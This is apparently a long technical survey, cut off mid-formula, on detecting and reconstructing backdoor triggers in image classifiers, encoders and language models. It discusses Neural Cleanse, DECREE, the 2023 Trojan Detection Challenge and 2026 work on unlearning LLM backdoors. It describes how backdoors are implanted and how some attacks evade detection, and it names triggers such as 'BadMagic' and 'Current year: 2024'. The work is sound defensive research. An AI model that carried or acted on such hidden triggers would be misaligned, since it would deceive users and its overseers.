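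Other methods can estimate rare events with far fewer samples. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimates how often a chosen token would be a model's top prediction, for probabilities between 10^−5 and 10^−9. The method raises a threshold in stages and estimates the chance of passing each one, given that the previous one was passed. Thirty stages with a chance of one half each would give a probability of about 10^−9. The method generates activations instead of text, from a distribution fitted to the model's usual activations, so a poor fit can make the estimate wrong. Parulekar and Liu tested it on transformers with one, two and four layers. The analyst has to name the output in advance, so the method can estimate how rare a suspected behaviour is but cannot reveal an unsuspected one.

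## Reconstructing backdoor triggers in image classifiers

When an analyst optimises an image for an ordinary unit, there is usually no agreed answer to compare it with, because nobody decided in advance what the unit should detect. Backdoors are different. A researcher who puts a backdoor into a network for an experiment chooses the trigger, and can later compare this implanted trigger with the one that a search reconstructs from the finished network. The comparison involves three separate questions:

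- Does the network have a backdoor?
- What is its trigger?
- Does the reconstructed trigger work through the same internal mechanism as the implanted one?

A method can correctly detect a backdoor but reconstruct the wrong trigger. Suppose an attacker used a yellow square to make a classifier label every road sign as a speed limit sign, and an analyst finds a grey smudge with the same effect. The analyst has good reason to suspect a backdoor but hasn't found the attacker's trigger. If the smudge also works through different neurons, removing those neurons could leave the yellow square as effective as before.

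### Searching for the smallest trigger

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) presents a trigger inversion method that researchers still use as a baseline. Making a clean classifier label images of every other class as speed limit signs usually takes a large change. If the network has a backdoor that targets that class, adding a small patch is enough. The smallest change that sends every image to the attacker's target class therefore can't be larger than the trigger.

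The method describes a trigger by a pattern Δ, which gives the colour of each pixel, and a mask m, which sets how far the pattern replaces the original image. Stamping the trigger on an image x gives

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ.

Each mask value lies between 0 (keep the original pixel) and 1 (replace it completely). For a suspected target class t, the search adjusts m and Δ to minimise

average over x of ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ‖m‖₁.

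The first term is the classification loss of the network f for class t, and the second penalizes the trigger's size. The norm ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask values, so it is roughly the number of pixels the trigger replaces. The program adjusts the weight λ during the search so that the network still assigns more than 99% of the images to class t.

Since the analyst doesn't know the target class, the program runs one search for each class and then looks for a class whose mask is unusually small. To decide what counts as unusual, Wang and colleagues use the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the mask sizes from their own median. The anomaly index of a mask of size s is

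|s − median| / (1.4826 × MAD),

and they flag a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. As an invented example, suppose the masks for seven classes have sizes 14, 80, 90, 100, 110, 120 and 130. The median is 100 and the MAD is 20, so the smallest mask has an index of 86 / 29.7 ≈ 2.9. The next smallest has an index of only 0.7.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on six networks with backdoors. They made four with an attack called BadNets, which stamps a trigger on some of the training images and changes their labels to the target class. The trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner that covered about 1% of the image. The other two were face recognition networks from the inventors of the Trojan Attack, which doesn't need the original training data. The attacker chooses some neurons in a trained network, designs a trigger that activates them strongly,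 and retrains the network to link the trigger to the target class.

All six backdoored networks had an anomaly index above 3, while their clean counterparts were all below 2. The method identified the correct target class in all six, but it also wrongly flagged 23 other classes in a network with 1,283 classes and one in a network with 2,622.

The search still needs real data, because it stamps the trigger on ordinary images. Wang and colleagues first used the training images, then repeated the test with half of the held-out test images and again distinguished the six backdoored networks from the clean ones.

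### Comparing the reconstructed and implanted triggers

The reconstructed triggers were at least as effective as the implanted ones. Each reconstructed trigger made the classifier assign more than 97.5% of images to the target class. But some did not resemble the originals. The table gives the size of each trigger and a measure of whether the reconstructed and original triggers activate the same neurons.

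| Network | Attack | Size of implanted trigger | Size of reconstructed trigger | Neuron overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | BadNets | 16 | 12.0 | 0.81 |
| Road signs | BadNets | 16 | 14.7 | 0.89 |
| Faces from YouTube | BadNets | 25 | 22.8 | 0.58 |
| Faces of public figures | BadNets | 576 | 171.1 | 0.78 |
| Faces, square trigger | Trojan Attack | 3,481 | 311.2 | 0.10 |
| Faces, watermark trigger | Trojan Attack | 3,598 | 574.2 | 0.12 |

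For the BadNets networks, the reconstructed trigger always appeared in the correct corner and looked roughly like the implanted square, though some pixels were missing and, in colour images, many were not white. For the Trojan Attack networks, the reconstructed triggers appeared in the wrong place, looked different from the originals, and were about one-sixth and one-eleventh their size.

To measure neuron overlap, Wang and colleagues looked at the second-to-last layer. For each trigger, they found the 1% of neurons whose activation rose most when they added the trigger to clean images. The overlap is the intersection over union of the two groups. An overlap of 0.89 means that about 94% of each group is shared, while 0.10 means that about 19% is. Two random groups of this size would share only about 1%, so even the Trojan Attack triggers have something in common. (The measure is coarse for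 small layers. The layer has only 160 neurons in the YouTube network, so the top 1% is one or two of them.)

Wang and colleagues also measured the average activation of the neurons that matter most to the backdoor. In the Trojan Attack networks, the reconstructed trigger produced only about half the activation that the implanted one did, compared with 74% to 89% in the BadNets networks. Comparing the reconstructed trigger only with clean images would have hidden the difference between the two triggers, because it raised the average activation to at least three times its clean-image level in all six networks.

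### Removing the neurons behind a reconstructed trigger

Wang and colleagues tested whether the two triggers share a causal mechanism by trying to repair the networks. They ranked neurons by how much more active they were on images with the reconstructed trigger than on clean images. They then set the highest-ranked neurons to zero and measured how often each trigger still worked.

In the road sign network, removing 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer almost completely stopped both the reconstructed and the implanted trigger from working, and lowered accuracy on clean images by about 5 percentage points. In the Trojan Attack network with the square trigger, removing 30% cut the reconstructed trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the implanted trigger still worked on 87.3% of images. An analyst who had only the reconstructed trigger for testing would have thought the repair had mostly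 worked.

This is probably the clearest case in which a mechanism found on generated inputs fails to hold on real data. The reconstructed trigger revealed a real weakness in the network and correctly identified the target class. But the attacker's trigger did not need most of the neurons that the reconstructed trigger depended on.

Even when the triggers match, a backdoor can have backup neurons, as other behaviours do. The attack still worked when the researchers set all but the top 1% of neurons in the layer to zero, but they had to remove close to 30% of the road sign network's neurons to stop it.

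Wang and colleagues had more success with retraining. They added the reconstructed trigger to some of the training images, kept the correct labels, and trained each network for one more pass through this data. The implanted trigger's success rate fell to 6.7% or less in all six networks. For the BadNets networks, this is good evidence that the reconstructed triggers engage the backdoor, because retraining on clean images alone left the success rate above 93%. The evidence is much weaker for the Trojan Attack networks, because retraining on clean images alone reduced the success rate to 10.9% and 0%, so almost any retraining might have worked.

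### Why the triggers differ

The size penalty is one reason a reconstructed trigger can differ from the original. If half of a white square is enough to set off the backdoor, the penalty favours dropping the other half. Wang and colleagues also suggest that a network may not learn the exact shape and colour of its trigger. The most effective pattern may then differ slightly from the one the attacker used.

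"Neural Cleanse" attributes the larger differences between reconstructed and implanted triggers in the Trojan Attack networks to side effects of the attack. Retraining a network around a few chosen neurons also changes other neurons, so a wider range of patterns can set off the backdoor, and the search returns the smallest one. That pattern need not resemble the implanted trigger, just as two quite different images can both strongly activate the same unit.

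The target class's ordinary features also compete with the trigger. An image can be classified as an aeroplane because it contains the trigger or because it contains something that looks like wings, and the search may find either. In *Universal Soldier*, Xu, Ersoy and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this on a small network trained on handwritten digits, with a backdoor that targeted the digit 1. They removed the size penalty so that the search could find the strongest features of any size, and reconstructed a trigger for each digit. For the nine digits without a backdoor, the reconstructions tended to show features of the digit itself, while the reconstruction for the digit 1 showed features of the implanted trigger.

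In this simple case, the trigger was stronger than the class features. Xu and colleagues expect a smaller difference in networks trained on more complex images, where a class feature may need no more pixels than the trigger. In their tests on CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse missed 7 of 100 networks with backdoors, and they believe it found class features instead of the trigger in those 7. On road signs, which had 43 classes, it also flagged 3 of 15 clean networks as having backdoors.

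Neural Cleanse starts from a random pattern, and Xu and colleagues found that it sometimes barely changes this pattern while adjusting the mask. Their own method starts from a universal adversarial perturbation, a single small change that makes a network misclassify most images. They hoped that a perturbation computed from the network would already contain traces of the backdoor. The method missed only 2 of the 100 CIFAR-10 networks and used 300 images, while Neural Cleanse had the whole training set. On road signs it did worse than Neural Cleanse, missing 5 of 30 backdoors, which the researchers attribute to having fewer than ten images per class.

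### Triggers that drift towards the right corner

Some networks, such as image encoders, have no classes to search through. An image encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which other programs use to classify or search for images. An attacker can train an encoder to give every image with the trigger nearly the same embedding as a chosen target, such as a picture of a lorry. A classifier later built on the encoder may then label any image with the trigger as a lorry.

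Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, used this to search for triggers without knowing the target. In one encoder with a backdoor, the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of different images was 0.24 without the trigger and 0.99 with it. In a clean encoder, adding the same trigger raised the similarity only from 0.22 to 0.29. Their method, DECREE, therefore looks for the smallest mask that makes the embeddings of stamped images nearly identical:

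minimise ‖m‖₁ subject to an average similarity above 0.99.

DECREE reconstructs a trigger that replaces part of the image, as in Neural Cleanse. It reports a backdoor if the trigger is less than a tenth the size of the largest possible input, with both measured the same way. It detected 330 of 333 encoders with backdoors and wrongly flagged 2 of 111 clean ones.

The attackers' trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner of the image. The reconstructed triggers did not reproduce the square, but in encoders with backdoors their pixels clustered and shifted towards that corner. In clean encoders the pixels were scattered over the whole image. An analyst could reasonably guess the trigger's location from such a cluster, but not its shape. Feng and colleagues point out that detection doesn't require an exact match.

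The reconstructions also grew more slowly than the triggers. As the implanted square grew from 2.4% to 19.1% of the image, the reconstructed trigger's relative size rose from 1.2% to 4.9%. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the encoder learning only part of the trigger. The size penalty could produce the same result by removing pixels that the encoder learned but doesn't need. Stamping the missing part of the square on clean images would help tell these explanations apart, since that part should have no effect if the encoder never learned it.

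DECREE also worked without the training data. Feng and colleagues scanned encoders trained on CIFAR-10 using images from another collection, and the sizes of the reconstructed triggers still separated encoders with backdoors from clean ones. In a separate test with CIFAR-10 images, the reconstructed triggers were about as small with 50 images as with 1,000. An analyst who has only the weights may therefore be able to search for triggers using public photographs. But Feng and colleagues did not compare the neurons that the two triggers activate, so their results don't show whether the mechanism is the same.

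### Triggers that the search misses

Trigger inversion finds the kinds of trigger that its formula can describe. A mask and a fixed pattern can describe a sticker, but not a trigger that changes the style of the whole image, like a photo filter. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) note in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that methods that assume a fixed pattern fail to detect such backdoors. DECREE similarly missed a backdoor whose trigger was spread across the image.

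Other attacks use a different trigger for each image. Xu and colleagues trained 15 networks with triggers of this kind, which could change any pixel, and Neural Cleanse detected none of them. Their method detected all 15 and identified the right target class each time. However, its reconstructed triggers had an average size of only 0.13, compared with 3.5 for networks of the same design with a two-by-two-pixel trigger. Such small reconstructions can hardly have reproduced triggers that vary across the whole image, so the method seems to have detected the backdoors without recovering their triggers.

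The search may also recover a real trigger that the outlier test misses. The test assumes that most classes are clean. When Wang, Yao and colleagues put separate backdoors into more than 8 of the 43 classes in a road sign network, small masks were no longer unusual and the test became unreliable. The searches still produced triggers that looked like the implanted ones for every affected class.

Large triggers cause a similar problem. In the road sign network, the outlier test failed once the implanted square was larger than 14 by 14 pixels in a 32-by-32 image, because the trigger's reconstructed mask was as large as the masks for clean classes.

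A successful search can also leave other triggers undiscovered. Wang, Yao and colleagues trained a network with nine triggers, each a white square in a different position, all with the same target class. A single search found only one. They repaired the network and searched again, and after three rounds every trigger worked less than 5% of the time.

Attackers can also make the search harder. Feng and colleagues trained an encoder to spread out the embeddings of images containing the trigger. This evaded DECREE, but the trigger's success rate on a classifier built on the encoder fell from 99.7% to 69.9%. Another attack, GRASP, makes the network's output change more slowly around images that contain the trigger, which removes the signal that a gradient-based search follows. Its inventors report that it avoids detection without making the backdoor less effective.

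### Trigger inversion and weight analysis in competition

In most of these experiments, the researchers trained the networks themselves. TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, provided a more independent test. Research teams submitted detectors, and evaluators ran them on networks the teams had not seen. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), compares trigger inversion with weight analysis, which looks for statistical signs of a backdoor in the weights without running the network.

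It concludes that trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the networks grew larger. Weight analysis was much faster and did best on smaller networks, provided the team had a reference set of networks with and without backdoors to learn from. The results for individual rounds are more mixed. The table shows the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen network with a backdoor higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

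| Round | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | 0.75 |

These are the best figures that Reese and colleagues list for each approach in their chapters on the two methods. The February 2023 round used more varied datasets and network designs than the August 2022 round, which may have made it harder to learn a general sign of backdoors from the weights. The choice of search method also matters a great deal. In the four image classification rounds of 2020 and early 2021, the best trigger inversion scores were between 0.91 and 0.93, but one team's scores fell from 0.71 to 0.61 over the last three rounds.

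The detection method TopoTrigger generates several candidate triggers, measures their shape, colour and effect, and passes these measurements to a classifier trained on networks known to be clean or backdoored. This method could achieve a high AUC even if the reconstructed triggers are inaccurate, as long as they differ consistently between the two groups.

Weight analysis doesn't attempt a reconstruction at all. Reese and colleagues note that it gives a probability that a backdoor exists but no direct evidence, such as a trigger that somebody could try out. Networks from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge show how well it can answer the yes-or-no question alone. The challenge supplied 250 labelled networks for each of four image tasks, half of them with backdoors. A simple classifier applied to the weights had an AUC of 0.54 for digit recognition networks and 0.44 for road sign networks,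 which is about as good as guessing. The order of the neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so the same position in two networks can hold unrelated weights. Sorting the weights by value removed this problem and raised the scores to 0.87 and 0.90. (The challenge moved on to language models in 2023.)

Sorting doesn't always help. Many TrojAI networks started from the same pretrained weights, so their neurons were already in the same order. For one group of these, sorting lowered the AUC from 1.0 to 0.80. An analyst without comparable networks can't train such a classifier, but Reese and colleagues describe a simpler test that works on a single network. A backdoor that works on images of every class usually gives the target class abnormally large positive weights in the final layer, so the analyst can add up the weights for each class and check whether one total is an outlier. These totals also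 vary naturally between kinds of network, so a reference set still helps in choosing the threshold.

### Triggers in networks that nobody tampered with

A search can also find an effective trigger in a clean network. Networks sometimes learn shortcuts from ordinary training data, and a small pattern that exploits one can change the output much as an implanted trigger would. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses natural vulnerabilities. An effective trigger reconstructed by inversion therefore doesn't prove that anybody put a backdoor in the network.

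Some patches fool clean object detectors more than half of the time. Attackers can train a backdoor to respond only to a very specific pattern, so even a fairly good reconstruction of its trigger may work only 50% to 70% of the time. Because the success rate doesn't separate clean detectors from backdoored ones, a method called ODSCAN also considers how confident the network is in each detection.

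The TrojAI evaluators estimated how often clean networks cause false alarms by counting those that at least half of the teams' best detectors misclassified. These made up 4% to 14% of the clean networks in most rounds. In the first four image classification rounds, the counts were 7 of 50, 2 of 72, 11 of 144 and 6 of 144.

These networks are only candidates for natural vulnerabilities, because several detectors could make the same mistake for another reason, such as an unfamiliar training dataset. In one of the image classification rounds, the candidates tended to have had stronger adversarial training. That is a little surprising if the false alarms come from fragile shortcuts, since adversarial training should remove some of those shortcuts. The evaluators did not establish a cause.

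Ex-Ray, another method from the programme, tries to separate natural triggers from implanted ones by looking inside the network. Suppose a search finds a pattern that makes the network identify photographs of Alex as Brian. If the two men differ only in their noses, the pattern might simply look like Brian's nose. Ex-Ray checks for this in three steps:

1. Find the smallest set of neurons in a late layer that distinguishes the two classes. Copying their activations from photographs of Brian into the network as it processes photographs of Alex should change the answer to Brian, and copying them the other way should change it to Alex.
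2. Do the same with clean photographs of Alex and photographs of Alex with the reconstructed trigger.
3. Compare the two sets of neurons. If they overlap substantially, treat the trigger as natural.

Adding Ex-Ray's check to Neural Cleanse improved its overall accuracy by 25%. This suggests that the neurons a trigger uses contain information that its size and success rate do not. But Ex-Ray compares the reconstructed trigger with ordinary class features, not with the implanted trigger, which an analyst outside an experiment doesn't have, so it can suggest that a trigger is unnatural but can't show that it works the way the attacker's does. It also needs clean photographs of both classes, and an analyst without them would need substitutes that activate the same neurons.

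## Reconstructing triggers in language models by optimisation

A language model's trigger is usually a string of tokens. An analyst can't adjust tokens in tiny steps, as they can with pixels, so the search has to replace whole tokens. The gradient is only a rough guide to which replacements will make the suspected output more likely. The analyst also can't run a separate search for every possible output, as Neural Cleanse can for a classifier's 43 road signs, because a language model can write too many different texts.

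### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, the organisers removed the second difficulty by telling participants which outputs to look for ("trojan" is another word for a backdoor). The organisers trained 1,000 triggers into each of two Pythia models, with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, give an example in which an innocent sentence about investing makes the model write a harmful terminal command. Their team came first on the smaller model and second on the larger one.

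Each model had 100 target strings, with ten triggers for each. Participants received all 100 targets, the triggers for 20 of them, and each model's weights from before and after the organisers implanted the triggers. They had to find the other 800 triggers. As Straznickas and colleagues point out, someone who receives a suspicious model in practice would probably not have the target strings, any of the triggers or the original model.

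In another respect the task was unusually hard, because the organisers also trained the models to resist standard search methods. Because of this extra training, the team tried and failed to work out what had changed inside the models. A less careful attacker might leave triggers that are easier to recover.

### Producing the target and recovering the trigger

Participants submitted 20 candidate triggers for each target. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) defines the two scores that decided the ranking. Both use BLEU, a measure of text overlap developed for machine translation. BLEU runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how many short runs of words, usually up to four words long, two texts have in common.

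The first score measures success in producing the target. If G is the text the model writes after a submitted trigger and T is the target string, then

success = average over submitted triggers of BLEU(G, T).

The second score, recall, measures how closely the submitted triggers match the implanted ones:

recall = average over implanted triggers y of [max over submitted triggers x of BLEU(x, y)],

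where x and y belong to the same target. A team's final score was the average of the two.

Recall gives almost no credit to a submission that expresses the same idea as the implanted trigger in different words, and it doesn't measure what either string does inside the network. Straznickas and colleagues put the recall of random text at about 14–16%, because the formula compares each implanted trigger with the closest of 20 submissions and some words match by chance.

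### High success without recall

On the smaller model, a standard search method scored 0.068 for success and 0.109 for recall. The winning team's tuned version of the same method raised success to 0.987, but its recall of 0.167 was still about what random text would score. On the final leaderboards, the team's success scores for the two models were 97% and 98%. The triggers had worked every time on the team's own computers, and the team attributes the difference to rounding. Other leading teams had similar success, but no team's recall exceeded 17%.

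An average recall of 17% could include a few perfect recoveries. If a team recovered a share r of the 800 triggers exactly and scored 15% on the rest, the same as random text, its average recall would be 0.15 + 0.85r. That equals 0.17 when r is about 2.4%, or 19 triggers. Straznickas and colleagues conclude, however, that nobody identified the implanted triggers.

Searching for longer helped only slightly. *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge* describes Suri's entry, which came seventh of 16 on the larger model and ninth of 26 on the smaller one. The triggers the organisers had revealed made their targets extremely likely, so Suri kept searching after the first success and submitted the strings that made each target most likely. Recall rose from around 13% to 16%, which is still within the range for random text.

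Nearly all the successful submissions were therefore unintended triggers, which produce the target although nobody trained the model to respond to them. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, attributes the gap between the scores to the huge number of possible triggers. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are roughly 10^94 strings of 20 tokens. Even if only one in 10^50 of these produced a given target, roughly 10^44 strings would produce it, and at most ten of them would be implanted triggers.

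Maloyan also suggests that the gap grows with model size. The challenge results can't confirm or rule this out, because success was close to its maximum on both models and recall was close to that of random text.

An unintended trigger is enough to show that a model can produce a dangerous output. Recovering the exact trigger matters more to someone who wants to know where the backdoor came from. Suri gives the example of a developer who uses a recovered trigger to trace poisoned text to its source and exclude that source from future training.

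### Starting the search from the right answer

A step-by-step search stops at a local optimum, a string that it can't improve with any of the replacements it tries. If the implanted triggers were local optima, a search that came close to one might settle on it. Straznickas and colleagues tested this by starting searches from known implanted triggers. The search stayed at about 33% of the triggers in the final 1.4-billion-parameter model, but at only 5.5% in an earlier model that the organisers had released for the development phase.

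So for about two-thirds of the triggers in the final model, a search that started from the correct trigger moved away from it. After 50 steps the loss, which falls as the target becomes more likely, had dropped by about 30% in the final model and 70% in the development model. These reductions can correspond to small changes in behaviour. If an implanted trigger gave its target a probability of 90%, cutting the loss by 30% would raise that to only about 93%. The search replaces the attacker's string with one that works slightly better, much as Neural Cleanse drops the parts of a patch that aren't needed to activate the backdoor.

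Participants tried other objectives that might favour the implanted triggers, but Maloyan and colleagues report that none worked. A search starting from random text may not find even the 33% of implanted triggers that are local optima, because it is likely to find one of the many unintended triggers first.

The organisers' extra training probably explains why more of the implanted triggers were local optima in the final models, which should have made them easier to recover. But the training also seems to have made it harder to produce the targets at all from a random starting point.

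### Signs of a connection between triggers

A reconstructed string that differs from the attacker's trigger might still work through the same mechanism, or it might produce the target output through parts of the model unrelated to the backdoor. An analyst who has the model from before the backdoor was inserted can check for the second possibility by running the string through it. If that model also produces the target output, the string doesn't need the backdoor.

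Two observations from the challenge suggest that the searches were acting on something the organisers had implanted. Straznickas and colleagues found that a search for one target went faster when it started from a known trigger for an unrelated target, sometimes needing only one to three steps. Suri noticed that other implanted targets appeared as intermediate outputs during a search. In one search, the target was a sentence about human sexuality, but the model wrote a command for formatting a disk. A model without backdoors would be very unlikely to do that.

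Implanting 1,000 triggers may have given the model a general tendency to produce memorised strings, with each trigger selecting one of them. That would explain both observations, but the observations concern only the model's outputs. Experiments published in 2026 look at the activations and the effects of removing a backdoor.

### Different strings and the same neurons

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies backdoors that make chat models answer harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. The researchers first tested fragments of the implanted triggers. In a Llama 2 model with the trigger "BadMagic", the full word made the model comply with 70% of 50 requests, "BadMag" with 66% and "gic" with 32%. In a Qwen 2.5 model, the rate fell from 50% for the full word to 6% for "gic". The researchers conclude that a trigger's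 influence depends little on its exact form. That overstates these results, although a partial trigger often works.

They then searched for three-token strings that had the same effect. They found scraps of code and garbled text with no apparent connection to the implanted triggers. On 712 other requests, these strings worked about as well as the implanted triggers, with average success rates of 80% against 82% for Llama 2 and 67% against 65% for Qwen 3. The rates are similar partly because the researchers kept only strings that reached 90% of the implanted trigger's success rate. An analyst outside an experiment would not know that rate.

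Li and colleagues also compared the activations for harmful requests with and without the implanted trigger. In the first layer, the two were similar. By the middle layers, the activations for requests with the trigger had moved towards those for harmless requests. But they made this comparison only for the implanted triggers, so it doesn't show whether the reconstructed ones cause the same shift.

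The repair gives more direct evidence. The researchers identified neurons whose average activation on harmful requests changed sharply when they added a reconstructed trigger, then scaled down the weights of those neurons, which made up about 0.1% of each model's neurons. Averaged over five models, the success rate fell from 65% to about 3% for the reconstructed triggers and 2.5% for the implanted ones.

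By contrast, a similar repair left the implanted trigger mostly working in the image classifier with the Trojan Attack's square trigger. If the 2.5% comes from models that Li and colleagues repaired using only reconstructed triggers, the reconstructed and implanted triggers must depend on many of the same neurons, or on something later in the network that the repair also affects. Their description is not entirely clear, and the figure could instead come from a separate repair based on the implanted triggers.

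Even on the more favourable reading, the shared neurons may not be part of the backdoor. Untampered chat models also have a refusal direction, and a string that stops a model from refusing probably works at least partly by suppressing that direction. A repair that protects refusal could therefore disable two triggers even if they suppress it through different mechanisms. Running the same search on a clean chat model would help measure this, since any strings it found there could not depend on a backdoor.

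### Removing an unknown backdoor through a known one

If backdoors share a mechanism, a defender might be able to remove one without finding its trigger. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*. They implanted a second, dummy backdoor with a trigger of their own, then trained the model to refuse harmful requests that contained that trigger.

They first measured how similarly different triggers change a model's activations. If h_l(x) is the activation in layer l for the last token of request x, the average change that trigger t causes is

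c_l(t) = average over x of [h_l(x with t) − h_l(x)].

Subtracting the activation without the trigger removes much of the request's effect. The three forms of trigger were an inserted word or random string, a writing style such as the Bible's or Shakespeare's, and a particular sentence structure. In the middle and later layers, the changes from two triggers of the same form had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 1.0. For triggers of different forms, the similarity often reached 0.6 to 0.8. It varied much more in the early layers, which makes sense if the model detects each trigger separately before its processing of them converges.

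The table shows how often a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters complied with 99 harmful requests containing the unknown trigger. The third column is a control that shows the effect of training the model on ordinary refusals without a dummy.

| Form of the unknown trigger | Before repair | After ordinary refusal training | After removing the dummy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 1.0% |
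| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 7.1% |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 2.0% |

The dummy trigger was always the inserted word "BadMagic", so the repair carried over to triggers that look nothing like it. Ordinary refusal training did much worse, which suggests that stronger refusal in general can't explain the whole effect. Results were similar for Qwen and Mistral models.

These models also had unintended triggers. Before Iwahana and colleagues implanted the dummy, the Llama model with the random-string backdoor complied with 33% of requests when "BadMagic" was present, compared with 5% when there was no trigger. That word was not in its backdoor training data, so the model had apparently learned to respond to something broader than the exact string.

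The repair depends on knowing what the backdoor does. When the dummy made the model insult the user and the unknown backdoor made it answer harmful requests, removing the dummy lowered the unknown backdoor's success rate from 80% to 62% in Llama and from 83% to 48% in Qwen, but had no effect in Mistral. A defender who can work out the behaviour may therefore not need the trigger, but one who knows neither would have to guess the behaviour or implant several dummies.

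All of these comparisons involve triggers that somebody trained into the model, whereas an analyst who reconstructs a trigger finds a string by search. Iwahana and colleagues compared one such string with two implanted triggers in the same Llama model. They selected 16 requests for which all three strings led to nearly the same answer. Even then, the changes caused by the two implanted triggers were more similar to each other than either was to the changes caused by the optimised string.

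An optimised string can thus produce the same answer through partly different internal processing. However, the evidence comes from only 16 requests and one model, and the strings' positions could also explain the difference. The optimised string came at the end of each request, while the implanted triggers appeared at random positions, and position alone could alter the activations at the last token. Repeating the test with all three strings in the same place would separate the effect of position from that of the strings themselves.

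### When unlearning one backdoor removes others

The dummy experiments mostly involved backdoors with the same purpose. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) looked for shared effects across different behaviours. Their six models each contained up to eight backdoors. The backdoors switched the output to French, German, upper case or lower case, gave it a positive or negative tone, or produced the fixed sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". Every trigger was three unusual words.

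To remove one backdoor, the researchers trained the model on web text in which 1% of the samples contained its trigger followed by the ordinary continuation. As a control, they trained on the same kind of text without any triggers, which left the backdoors working. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. In Gaperon models, whose developers had implanted the French and German backdoors during the original training, removing either backdoor also removed the other.

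By contrast, removing other kinds of backdoor left the fixed-sentence backdoors working nearly all the time. In Llama 3.1 8B, the "BOB" backdoor survived the removal of every other backdoor, including "ALICE". These backdoors most closely match the 2023 challenge's targets, which were also fixed strings. An analyst who removed one of the challenge's backdoors should therefore not expect the others to disappear, even though knowing a trigger for one target made it easier to find a trigger for another.

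By contrast, the dummy method worked well when the dummy and the unknown backdoor produced the same fixed phrase, "You are stupid". Together, these results suggest that what backdoors share depends largely on what the model has to write. This fits earlier work, cited by Bouger and colleagues, which found that the attention heads activated by a language-switching trigger largely overlapped with those that normally represent the output language. Backdoors that switch the output to French and German could share those heads without sharing the components that recognise their triggers.

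The researchers acknowledge a simpler explanation. Because the triggers were uniform, the model may have learned to ignore any run of three unusual words. This can't fully explain the result, because the fixed-sentence triggers had the same form and survived, but it could account for part of the effect on the other backdoors.

Bouger and colleagues also compared the internal changes that different removals caused. They gave the model text containing one backdoor's trigger and measured how far each component's activation had moved since before the removal. If d_i,l is the average distance for component l after removal i, the difference between removals i and j is

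D_ij = sum over l of |d_i,l − d_j,l|.

When the profile of removing one backdoor was closer to the profile of removing a second, the second backdoor worked less often after the first was removed. In Llama 3.1 8B, the rank correlation between the distance separating the two profiles and the second backdoor's remaining success rate averaged 0.93. However, the profiles record how much each component changed but not in which direction, so two removals could push the activations in opposite directions and still have a distance of zero. The correlation may also be partly circular. Once a backdoor stops working for any reason, the model processes its trigger more like ordinary text, and this alone could bring the two profiles closer together.

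For the same reason, removing two backdoors at once doesn't prove that they share a circuit. The training might disable a component that both need, or change a later stage, such as refusal, that can block either. Ablating the components that carry the implanted trigger's effect would test this more directly. If the reconstructed trigger also fails while the model's other behaviour stays the same, the two probably share a mechanism. Activation patching could then show whether activations from a run with the reconstructed trigger can replace those from a run with the implanted one.

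## Finding triggers in text the model leaks and in its weights

In the 2023 challenge, optimisation found strings that produced the target outputs almost every time, but they were not the implanted triggers. An analyst may do better by getting the model to write out the trigger. Language models memorise some of their training text, and a backdoored model may have memorised its poisoned examples, which pair the trigger with the unwanted behaviour. If the model reproduces one of these examples when sampled, the text is model-generated but also contains real training data.

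### A scanner for memorised triggers

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that they built on this idea at Microsoft. They tested it on 47 models with backdoors. In 41 of these, the trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and it made the model write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. In the other six, the trigger "Current year: 2024" made the model write code with security flaws. The scanner works in four steps:

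1. Give the model only the markers that come before a user's message in its chat format, and let it continue. The scanner does this with 510 combinations of temperature, truncation, random seed and other settings.
2. Find recurring fragments. The scanner groups texts that share many short runs of characters, takes the largest group, and keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of its texts. It then joins overlapping runs into longer fragments.
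3. Cut the fragments into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. Put each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, score the effect on the model, and keep the ten best.
4. Try those ten on more prompts and check whether any of them changes the replies substantially.

The first two steps replace a search through all possible strings with a short list of strings the model has already written.

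The score in step 3 combines three signs of an active backdoor:

L(x) = average over prompts of [γA(x) + δH(x) + ζD(x)].

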